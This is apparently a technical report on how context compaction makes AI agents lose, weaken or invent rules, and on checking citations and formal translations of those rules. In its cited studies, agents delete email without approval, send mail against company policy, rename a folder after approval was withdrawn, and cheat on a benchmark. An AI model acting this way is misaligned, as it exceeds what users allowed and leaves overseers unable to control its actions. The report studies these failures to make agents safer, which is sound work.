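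Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this as Yue's own account. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, and one incident can't show how often compaction causes this kind of failure.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction* by giving an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the model compacted it. The researchers then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to go on but did not approve any deletions. They ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds for each of five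 versions of the message.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the next user message | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%). These percentages are less precise than they look because sessions with the same seed aren't fully independent.

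In the other 47 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing, so someone watching only its behavior would have missed most of the lost rules. But 13 sessions went wrong even with the rule restated, so finding a rule in the agent's context doesn't prove that the agent will follow it.

### Measuring retention and compliance separately

Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, a set of tests that scores these two outcomes separately. It tests side constraints, their term for instructions about how to do a task that stay in force for later turns. They inserted 15 such constraints into chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens each, then compacted the result. Retention is the share of summaries in which a judge model, GPT-5.4, finds the constraint. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model working from the summary picks the permitted answer from two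 options.

On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. That average hides large differences. Two methods that don't ask a language model for a summary, such as keeping only the five latest turns, kept none. GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one setting and as little as 6.7% in another. (A separate table in the paper gives averages of only 1.1% to 11.6% for the three kinds of session, probably because it covers a different mix of methods.)

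Compliance looked much better than retention. In the tool-use sessions in that table, the summaries kept 11.6% of the constraints, but the model still picked the permitted answer 54.4% of the time. With two options, guessing gives 50%. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues calculate an effective retention:

effective retention = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀)

Here c₁ is compliance after compaction, c₀ is compliance when the model never saw the rule, and c₂ is compliance when the rule's exact text comes after the summary. In the tool-use sessions, c₁ was 54.4% and c₂ was 98.4%. If c₀ were 50%, effective retention would be 4.4/48.4, or about 9%, which describes the damage much better than 54.4% does.

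In the tool-use sessions, the best methods kept about 90% of constraints when the conversation had 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000, although the summaries stayed about the same length. Constraints survived more often if they came near the end of the conversation or if the user repeated them. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% for one combination of model and prompt. Instructions about how to reach an answer were the most likely to disappear. In the chats, fewer than 40% of constraints survived even when the summarisation prompt included a specific request for them.

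The inserted constraints often had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, which may have made them easy to drop. But no method kept more than 28.6% even of the 126 constraints that already occurred in real GitHub issues.

### Good task scores can hide lost rules

Salle and colleagues tested more capable models on longer jobs. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task prompt includes three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A judge model read each compaction summary and counted the missing rules.

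On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. Part of the increase in lost rules may therefore reflect which models produced the later summaries, since the GPT models could compact 15 to 28 times in a run.

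Salle and colleagues tested compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which greatly changed the number of compactions. Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models that could handle a million tokens and compacted often enough to test. But on PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at the higher thresholds and 0.38 at the lowest.

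The loss doesn't show up in these benchmarks because the goal is fixed and the agent can reread its progress in files. An agent can finish the program without a rule against copying. Agents did cheat in some runs, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started.

Real coding sessions had a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 user constraints from 44 sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them:

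| Type of constraint | Lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what not to do or touch) | 36.8% |
| All constraints | 19% |

With a judge from another model family, the measured overall loss was 24.5%, so the exact figures depend on the judge. The difference between the types is still large enough to matter, because many rules in a safety specification are scope exclusions. A summary can keep more than 90% of the feature requirements and still lose over a third of the things the user told the agent not to do.

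### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured what agents do when a later request conflicts with a rule from before the compaction. In one of the nine tasks, a company policy bans email to outside addresses, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule. Chen ran each of seven models 27 times in every condition.

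| What the agent had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, including the rule | 0% |
| A compacted version of the conversation | 30% |
| A conversation that never contained the rule | 47% |

The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. It also depended on the rule, rising by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow the general norms without being told to, so tests of a compaction system should use rules that a model wouldn't follow by default.

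Two further experiments suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it had the full conversation, even at 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. A safety test of the acting model alone would miss this effect, since the model that writes the summaries matters at least as much.

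Chen forced the summaries to be very short, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and 7% of runs broke one. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and 28% of runs broke one. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

### Invented permissions and weakened rules

A summary can also contain a rule that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) ran two small open-weight models on made-up office and coding tasks with a complete record of what each agent was allowed to do. Two copies of the same Claude model then looked for restrictions and permissions that the record didn't support.

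| Model writing the summary | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% of summaries | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates could be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. Human readers also found more of these errors than the AI readers did.

False permissions were rare but could be harmful. In one case, a person approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. An agent working from that summary renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Over two sets of replays, removing false approvals cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu pooled those sets after seeing the main results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in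 48 runs. Of 42 false permissions in the held-out tasks, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve, so these two situations are good places to start checking.

The evidence that invented restrictions change an agent's behavior is weaker. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and in 119 without the invented restriction, not a significant difference. Many of these restrictions seem to have come from the vague line "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Replacing that line with a sentence about where approval requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

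A summary can also keep a rule but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer blocks a document from being shared because it lacks security approval. The note to the next agent mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the agent tries to send the document.

Sun and colleagues wrote their notes to weaken rules in this way, so their results don't measure how often it happens naturally. They found that the part of a rule that matters most to the next agent is the label marking a problem as a blocker. With the weakened notes, agents chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding the label reduced this to 0%, while adding a statement of the missing approval reduced it only to 73.4%.

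In another test by Sun and colleagues, agents' good behavior again hid the damage to their notes. Telling the agents to check for authorization before acting cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, but the notes were the same in both conditions, and 95.3% of them no longer presented the rule as binding. The next agent to receive such a note might not have the same instruction.

### What a keyword check can detect

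These studies measure how often rules are lost, changed or invented, but none tests whether ROUGE, BLEU or embedding similarity can be used to certify a summary. The closest evidence comes from Chen, who used a keyword check as a second test of whether a policy had survived compaction.

The keyword check agreed with a judge model in 83% of cases. Agents broke the rule in 1% of the 207 runs where the check found the policy, and in 43% of the 360 runs where it didn't. These figures include runs where Chen deliberately interfered with the compaction, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. The judge's labels weren't perfect either. When three judge models scored 81 compacted conversations, pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of them, though one of the three was useless because it marked every rule as lost.

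The result makes sense for rules that vanish completely. A summariser short of space often leaves out a whole rule, along with its distinctive words. Searching for each rule separately is essential because losing one rule hardly changes the overlap score of a long text.

An inverted rule still has the right words. Suppose a program reports that the running rule survived whenever the summary contains words beginning with "approv" and "delet":

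| Line in the summary | Keyword check | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No line about approval | not found | lost |
| "Must not delete a file unless the user has approved the deletion." | found | kept |
| "Must not delete a file if the user has approved the deletion." | found | inverted |
| "The user has approved the deletion." | found | replaced by a permission, which may be false |
| "User approval is a formality and can follow the deletion." | found | no longer prevents anything |
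| "Get the user's consent before removing any file." | not found | kept |

Adding "unless" to the keyword list would catch the third line, but it would also reject good paraphrases such as "Delete a file only if the user has approved the deletion." It would also miss a line such as "The agent must delete a file unless the user has approved the deletion." Chen compared summaries that had the policy with summaries that lacked it, so the 83% agreement gives no information about rules that were kept but inverted.

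Chu's results show how hard it is to infer permissions from wording, even with more elaborate rules. The flagging program compared sentences about approval with the record of what was allowed. It flagged 289 summaries for an unsupported permission, but the AI readers confirmed only 39 of them. Most of the others correctly stated that an action needed no approval or that a request was still pending.

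A keyword search that finds nothing is a good reason to read the summary, but any sentence a search does find still needs checking. Finding invented rules requires a separate check of each rule in the summary against the conversation.

### Keeping the exact words

The safest way to preserve a rule is to keep its original wording. A program can then check character by character that the agent's context contains the rule, so no judge has to decide whether a rewrite changed its meaning.

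Chen tested this by storing each policy outside the part of the conversation that the model summarises and putting it back word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models. In a smaller test, the violation rate was also 0% when the relevant rule was among 15 others. The agents didn't become too cautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the policy in the full conversation.

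Many safety specifications are short enough to leave uncondensed. Fifty rules of 14 words each come to 700 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens, which is 1% of a 100,000-token context. Condensing them would save very little space and create 50 rewritten rules to check.

Rules are easy to find when an operator writes them in a separate file, but when users give them during a conversation, a program has to pick them out. Wang and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any constraint to a list that then appeared after every summary. The list contained 90.3% of the constraints in the chats, 93.7% in the tool-use sessions and 95.1% in the research sessions. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Processing 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

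That is a big improvement, but the list still missed 5% to 10% of the constraints. The test also accepted reworded entries if they had the right meaning. A model that rewords a rule while extracting it can introduce the same errors as a summary. It is safer to have the model identify the relevant sentence and a program copy it.

An exact copy can also be hard to interpret outside its original conversation. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" doesn't specify which inbox it covers, and an agent could take a later "continue" as the go-ahead. The stored text should include enough of the original message to make both points clear. Chen's method doesn't cover implied constraints, which have no sentence to copy.

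Approvals need their own record because they change during a task. Even with a perfect copy of the rule, the agent can't tell whether the user has approved a particular deletion. If the summary wrongly includes that approval, the agent can follow the rule exactly and still delete the wrong file. The record should list who approved what and whether they later withdrew the approval.

Even with all this in place, the agent may disobey, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule showed. Software outside the model can block an easily recognised action, such as deletion, until the record contains an approval.

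Some rules do need rewriting, for example because the specification is too long to keep in context or because another program needs it in a formal language. Each rewritten rule then needs to pass the checks on meaning before anyone signs it off. The summariser also needs its own test, using the actual rules, conversations of realistic length and several rounds of compaction. That test needs repeating whenever the model or its summarisation prompt changes.

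## Checking that a cited passage supports a claim

A transcription is easier to check when each claim in it comes with a passage from the source, because a reader can compare two short texts instead of searching a whole document. The passage needs checking too. Whether a citation is correct depends on four separate questions, and word matching can settle some of them.

| Question | What word matching can do |
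|---|---|
| Does the quotation exist? | Answer it, if the match has to be exact |
| Does it come from the cited document? | Usually answer it, unless several documents contain the same words |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Find passages worth reading |
| Did the writer rely on the passage? | Nothing |

All four assume that the cited document is real. A database lookup settles most cases, but a failed lookup doesn't prove that a model invented the source. Typing and matching errors have always produced some unmatched citations, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate from before language models as a baseline.

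A quotation can be false even when the cited source is real. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a genuine 2003 opinion, and quoted two sentences about a lawyer's duty to supervise. The sentences reflect principles that courts discuss in that line of cases, but they don't appear in the opinion.

Researchers have no standard way to score citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found 300 different metrics. Exact match and BLEU are widely used to score whether an answer is correct. Entailment models are the most common way to test whether a source supports a text, but some papers use ROUGE, which measures shared words. A reported "citation score" may therefore measure word overlap, so readers need to check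 which metric the paper used.

### Finding a quotation in its source

In *EVis+*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use word matching to find quoted text, a task it can do. Their system reads collections of scientific papers and produces short findings, each with quoted passages as evidence. They audited all 1,338 quoted passages from eight collections, using a program that searched the collection for the text most similar to each passage, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and hyphenation.

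| Class | Similarity to the source | Share of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | exact match with part of the source | 24.1% |
| Near-verbatim | at least 90% | 41.9% |
| Paraphrased | 60% to 90% | 26.8% |
| Not found | below 60% | 7.3% |

The program found 92.7% of the passages, and 95.4% of those came from the paper that the system had cited. Results varied between collections. The program found only 76.2% of the passages about microalgae, and only 82.6% of the hydrogeology passages it found came from the cited paper.

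This is good evidence that most of the passages come from real sources, but weaker evidence that they are quoted accurately, because only about a quarter matched exactly. Some of the differences may come from errors in extracting text from PDF files, but a similarity score can't distinguish these errors from changes in meaning.

The score uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A common way to normalise it is to divide by the length of the longer text:

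similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The running rule has 74 characters without its full stop. Deleting "not" and one space takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/74, or 0.95, and the reversed rule counts as near-verbatim. The same deletion passes in any quotation whose original has at least 40 characters, because four edits are then at most 10% of its length. For a 300-character quotation, the similarity is 0.99.

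| Quotation of the running rule | Similarity | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "a file" becomes "any file" | 0.97 | near-verbatim |
| "not" missing | 0.95 | near-verbatim |
| "unless" becomes "if" | 0.92 | near-verbatim |
| "a file" becomes "a temporary file" | 0.88 | paraphrased |
| Quotation ends after "a file" | 1.00 | verbatim |

Requiring an exact match would catch the first four, including the harmless one, but not the last, because "The agent must not delete a file" is part of the source. A program that lets a quotation replace words in the middle with an ellipsis could also wrongly accept "The agent must ... delete a file".

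A better use of approximate matching is to find the place in the source and then show the reader the source's own text. The summariser in Guan (2026), *Attributable by Construction*, does something close to this. A language model copies a quotation for each claim, and a program searches the source for an exact match, then a close one, and discards the claim if it finds neither. The final summary points to the matching source passage, so the reader doesn't depend on the model's copy. The quotation can still match the wrong place if the same words occur more than once.

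### Finding a relevant passage

When a citation fails, a program can look for another passage that supports the claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well word matching does this. The test used QASA, a set of questions about research papers in which people have labelled the passages that support each answer. For each of 1,375 answers, a ranking method had to pick the right passage from the candidates.

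The word-matching method was the keyword formula BM25:

BM25 = Σ IDF(w) × f(w) × (k + 1) / (f(w) + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, which here is the answer. The term f(w) is the number of times w occurs in the passage, and IDF(w) is larger for words that few passages contain. The constants k and b limit the effect of repeated words and long passages. The formula ignores word order, so swapping "agent" and "user" in a passage does not change its score.

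| Ranking method | Right passage ranked first |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 76% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 74% |
| BM25 | 69% |
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check support | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51% |
| Random choice | 3% |

BM25 needs no language model and beat three of the five that Goo and colleagues tried. Their abstract says it matches the best open model, but that is true only when the answer and the right passage share a lot of vocabulary. They divided the answers by token Jaccard:

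| Word overlap between answer and passage | Answers | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Lower half | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Lowest quarter | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 |

Overall, Gemma found 177 passages that BM25 missed, and BM25 found 80 that Gemma missed. BM25 is probably good enough to find the relevant rule for a transcription in the source's own words, but it would often pick the wrong rule for a plain-language rewrite.

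### Why a relevant passage may not support the claim

A passage that contradicts a claim usually uses the same words as the claim, because it is about the same things. Goo and colleagues measured this on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human-labelled evidence. The average token Jaccard was almost the same for supporting evidence (0.064) and contradicting evidence (0.055), while the average AttrScore-3B support scores were 0.83 and 0.50. Goo and colleagues therefore use BM25 only to suggest a passage, and check it with AttrScore before changing the citation.

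In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum.

A passage can also be on topic without addressing the claim. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had models classify 1,752 health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The study scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Small biomedical models scored 0.547 with the claim alone and 0.692 with the right evidence. With abstracts from a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, they scored only 0.386, so irrelevant evidence was worse than none, at least for models of this kind.

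Language models make this mistake with legal citations too. Verma took citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, changing either the cited case or only the page number. Thirteen models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, then judged whether the cited text supported the claim.

| Altered citations detected | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
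| Different case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Same case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models could read the text of the cited page, but they often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right legal topic. Extended reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 still missed 40% of the wrong pages in the opinions. Telling the models to check the page itself raised detection by 10 to 28 percentage points on opinions, but it also led to more false alarms. The labels are somewhat noisy, since a neighboring page may happen to support the claim. On a small sample, three legal analysts agreed with the labels 84% to 88% of the time.

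Many rules in a safety specification share a topic, as neighboring pages of an opinion do. If ten rules concern file deletion, a model could accept any of them as support for a claim about an eleventh.

### How reliable are citation verifiers?

A verifier is a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as verifiers on 624 pairs of claims and cited web pages. The pairs came from one long report covering 25 topics, and about 60% of the claims contained deliberate errors. Six models proposed the correct labels, and a person reviewed every label.

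The verifiers rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of error. Negations were among the easiest errors to catch, while partial truths, understatements and facts credited to the wrong person were the hardest. The verifiers were much worse at accepting good citations, rejecting between 18% and 47% of the claims that the page supported. Their F1 scores for support ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the test doesn't show that any one verifier was best. A model that cost 49 times as much as the cheapest had no clear advantage.

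These detection rates look far better than Verma's because the tests involve different errors. Many of Leung and colleagues' edits make the claim conflict with the page, which gives the verifier something specific to notice. A wrong page number usually leaves the claim without support, so the verifier has to notice that something is missing. A claim that drops an exception can cause either problem, depending on whether the cited passage includes the exception. The test's 19 error types include overgeneralisation but not dropped exceptions.

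Verifiers can also differ widely in strictness. Goo and colleagues compared five on 208 labelled pairs from SciFact:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa (entailment) | 25% | 97% |

Suppose a document has 100 cited claims and 10 of them lack support. At these rates, AttrScore would pass about five of the 10 and send about 14 claims to a person. DeBERTa would pass fewer than one of the 10 but send 77 claims to a person. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore for its low cost, since it runs locally on a single GPU. Its leniency also suits a tool that shouldn't discard good citations. For a safety specification, the stricter setting makes more sense because a false certificate usually does more harm than extra reading.

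Much of the difference comes from the cutoff each verifier uses. When Goo and colleagues ignored the cutoffs and compared how well three of the verifiers ranked the pairs, the AUROCs were all between 0.87 and 0.90. But the choice of verifier greatly affects published results. On the same set of AI-written answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The verifiers also flagged different citations, with one accepting between 60% and 80% of those that another flagged.

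To choose a cutoff with a known detection rate, Goo and colleagues use a method called split conformal calibration. They take n pairs known to be unsupported, sort their support scores from lowest to highest, and set the cutoff at the score in position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

Flagging every citation that scores at or below that score should catch at least a fraction 1 − α of the unsupported ones. With 99 known pairs and a target of 90%, k is 90. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, and only if the new errors resemble the known ones.

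Goo and colleagues first calibrated on the wrong passages from QASA, which were easy to reject. A cutoff that caught 90% of those caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the evidence was on topic. Raising the cutoff enough to catch 90% of the harder cases meant flagging about 46% of all citations in actual use. Someone calibrating a verifier for rules should therefore use errors such as missing exceptions and swapped parties rather than passages from unrelated rules.

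### Quotations that leave out a condition

An exact quotation from the right document can still be too short to support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 language models 222 medical questions and the relevant sections of clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations, allowing small differences in formatting and ellipses, and a language-model judge then decided whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim.

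| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A check of the quotations alone would give Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 the same rating, although one fully supported half as many of its claims as the other. Most of the unsupported claims were not false. When a program searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1% (last column), because the evidence was usually there but the model had quoted too little of it.

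Partial support is a serious problem for rules because the missing part may be a condition. Suppose a transcription states "The agent may delete a file" and quotes "the user has approved the deletion". The quotation is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't show that the agent may delete files without approval.

The quotation audit in *EVis+* has the same limitation. One finding stated that carbon dioxide above 10% reduces the growth of algae, but the cited paper had tested only 10%. A researcher with no previous knowledge of those papers noticed the error, but the audit could not detect it because the quoted passage was in the paper. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

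A verifier that explains its verdict makes such errors easier to confirm. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to match each part of a claim with part of the source and mark it as a match, a mismatch or not found. If the claim fails, the model also names one of six errors, including a flipped negation and an inflated scope. If it marks "unless approved" as not found, a person can check that in seconds. But the explanations don't make the verdicts more accurate. SEVA's F1 was 69.0 on the main test, compared with 81.2 for a larger model that answers only yes or no and had far more training data.

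### Claims that cite several sources

Some summarisers combine statements that appear to match from different documents into one claim and cite all of them. If the statements don't match, at least one citation will point to a source whose meaning differs from the claim's.

Guan's system does this for news articles. It groups claims whose embeddings are close, then confirms each merge with a two-way entailment check. The check is necessary because "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar embeddings. Without it, merge precision fell from 90% to 71%.

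That is strong evidence for adding an entailment check to embedding similarity, but one in ten merged pairs was still wrong, so someone combining several policies into one specification should keep the original rules separate until a person has confirmed that they match.

Guan's results also show that a citation can lead to a specific passage that doesn't fully support the claim. The program drops any summary sentence that it can't trace to a specific stretch of source text, but human annotators judged 89% of the claims fully supported. Precise citations did make the annotators faster, at 9 seconds per claim compared with 31 seconds when the citation was to a whole document.

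### Whether the writer relied on the passage

A passage can support a claim without having influenced it. Of the 126 methods in Schreieder and colleagues' survey that use outside sources, 18% generate the text first and search for evidence afterwards. Their citations may be accurate, but they don't show why the model wrote what it did.

Comparing the finished text with the source can't show whether the citations were added after the text was written. Guan tested a version of the system that assigned citations after writing the summary, with everything else unchanged. Citation precision fell only from 84 to 79, although 11% of the sentences had no citation. A reader who saw only the cited sentences would have had trouble telling the two versions apart.

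A log of the model's context can rule out reliance, since a model can't have used a passage it never received. Showing that the model did use the passage takes an experiment, such as changing the passage and running the model again. Support matters more than reliance for certifying a transcription, but reliance becomes important when a claim turns out to be wrong and someone needs to find the cause.

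### An order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because a failure can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Look up the cited document and confirm that it is the right version.
2. Search it for the quotation. If the match isn't exact, replace the quotation with the source's own words.
3. Extend the passage until it contains the complete rule, with every condition, exception and definition that applies.
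4. Ask whether the full passage supports every part of the claim. A strict verifier can sort the claims, but a person should read the ones that matter most.
5. If the claim fails, check the writer's log for the text it worked from.

Suppose a summary of a safety specification states, "The agent must not delete any file." It cites the current file policy and quotes "The agent must not delete a file." The quotation matches the policy exactly, but an older version contains the same words, so the quotation doesn't show which version the writer used.

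The full rule ends with "unless the user has approved the deletion", which the short quotation left out. The short quotation supported the claim, but the full rule does not, because the claim omits this exception. The claim is therefore stronger than the rule and fails the check. According to the log, the writer had received only the older version, which had no exception. Every other claim from that version also needs checking against the current policy.

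## Comparing a translated rule with a trusted formal version

Many rules are eventually written in a formal language, such as logic, an access policy, a database query or program code. If a correct formal version of a rule already exists, we can check a new translation against it. For many kinds of rule, a program can determine whether the two versions ever give different verdicts, which no check on English text can do.

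### Same symbols, different rule

Let "delete" mean that the agent deletes the file, and "approved" mean that the user has approved that deletion. The running rule becomes:

delete implies approved

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the reference formula, "delete implies approved", rules out only deletion without approval. "Approved implies delete" has the same three symbols, but it is false when the user approves a deletion and the agent leaves the file alone, so it requires approved deletions and allows unapproved ones. "Not approved implies not delete" looks less like the reference but is true in exactly the same cases.

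The table shows the results of different checks on five translations. The two tests are an approved deletion and a case with neither approval nor deletion. The reference allows both.

| Translation | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | Exact match | Compiles | Two tests | Proved equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved implies delete | changed | 1.00 | no | yes | pass | no |
| approved implies not delete (the "if" version) | changed | 0.86 | no | yes | fail | no |
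| not approved implies not delete | kept | 0.75 | no | yes | pass | yes |
| delete implies delete | changed | 0.67 | no | yes | pass | no |
| not delete, or approved | kept | 0.57 | no | yes | pass | yes |

A wrong translation gets the best ROUGE-1 score, and a correct one gets the worst. Even "delete implies delete", which is true whatever the agent does and so forbids nothing, scores higher than a correct translation. Text scores do worse on formulas than on English because a formal language has few symbols. Two formulas about the same subject share most of their symbols, and their meaning depends on how those symbols are arranged.

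### BLEU and exact match

Formal statements of the same theorem can differ in their variable names, the order of their assumptions or the definitions they use. In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) conclude that BLEU therefore can't distinguish a rewording from a different claim.

Chip designers write assertions, formal statements about a circuit's signals that must always hold. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, had eight language models translate 79 English descriptions into assertions, then used a commercial tool to test whether each was equivalent to an expert's version. BLEU, a word-overlap score, had almost no correlation with equivalence (0.06 and 0.09 in two comparisons). Llama 3.1 8B had the highest BLEU of the eight models, but only 20% of its assertions were equivalent to the expert's, compared with 46% for GPT-4o.

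Other text scores have the same problem. Shin, Hemmati and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, studied programs that write the final check in a software test. They found no significant correlation between seven text scores and two measures of the check's usefulness: how much of the code the test ran, and how many deliberately inserted bugs it caught. In one example, the developer had written `assertNull` and the model wrote `assertEquals(null, in)`. Both check that the variable `in` is empty, but the BLEU score was 0.21. On one software project, GPT-3.5 had the best results on all seven text scores and the worst on the measures of usefulness. Catching bugs is much closer to what a developer needs than sharing words with the reference, though it isn't the same as being equivalent to the reference.

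Exact match has the opposite weakness, because it fails every harmless rearrangement. It gives no false passes if both formulas use the same definitions, since identical text then guarantees identical meaning. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a paper on translating software requirements, still relies on text comparison and doesn't test equivalence. It reports exact-match rates of 94.5% to 96.7% on three benchmarks and BLEU scores of at least 0.97. Such high rates are possible because the benchmark formulas are short, regular and full of placeholders. The remaining 3% to 6% could be errors or harmless rearrangements, and neither score can distinguish the two.

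### Whether the translation compiles

A formula compiles if a program accepts its grammar, its terms and the way they fit together. All five translations of the running rule compile. *Sage* (2026), a system for translating mathematics, lists dropped constraints and empty placeholder definitions among the defects that compilers can't detect. For example, a deletion policy that has lost its approval condition still compiles.

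Compilation rates can be far higher than accuracy. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned requirements for robots that work with people into formal queries. The grammar was right in 95.8% of the queries and the meaning in 77.8%.

The gap is wider in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which translates English into linear temporal logic, a language for rules about what happens before, after or until something else. *NeuroNL2LTL* also checks that each formula can be true in some case and false in another, which would catch "delete implies delete". Of the system's outputs, 86.2% passed all these checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference.

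*ProofNet* (2023), an early benchmark of mathematical translation, recommended the compilation rate as an easily measured predictor of accuracy. When a model received relevant examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points and its compilation rate by 21.5, while its BLEU score fell by more than 10 points. The compilation rate rose with accuracy, but anyone using it to estimate the improvement would have greatly overestimated it.

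A word-overlap score can also move in the wrong direction. In *FVRuleLearner*, Wan, Ho and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 60 hardware assertions, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. The table compares their results with those of the other benchmarks.

| Task | Model | BLEU | Compiles | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 expert-written assertions | GPT-4o | 0.50 | 91% | 46% |
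| 79 expert-written assertions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 84% | 20% |
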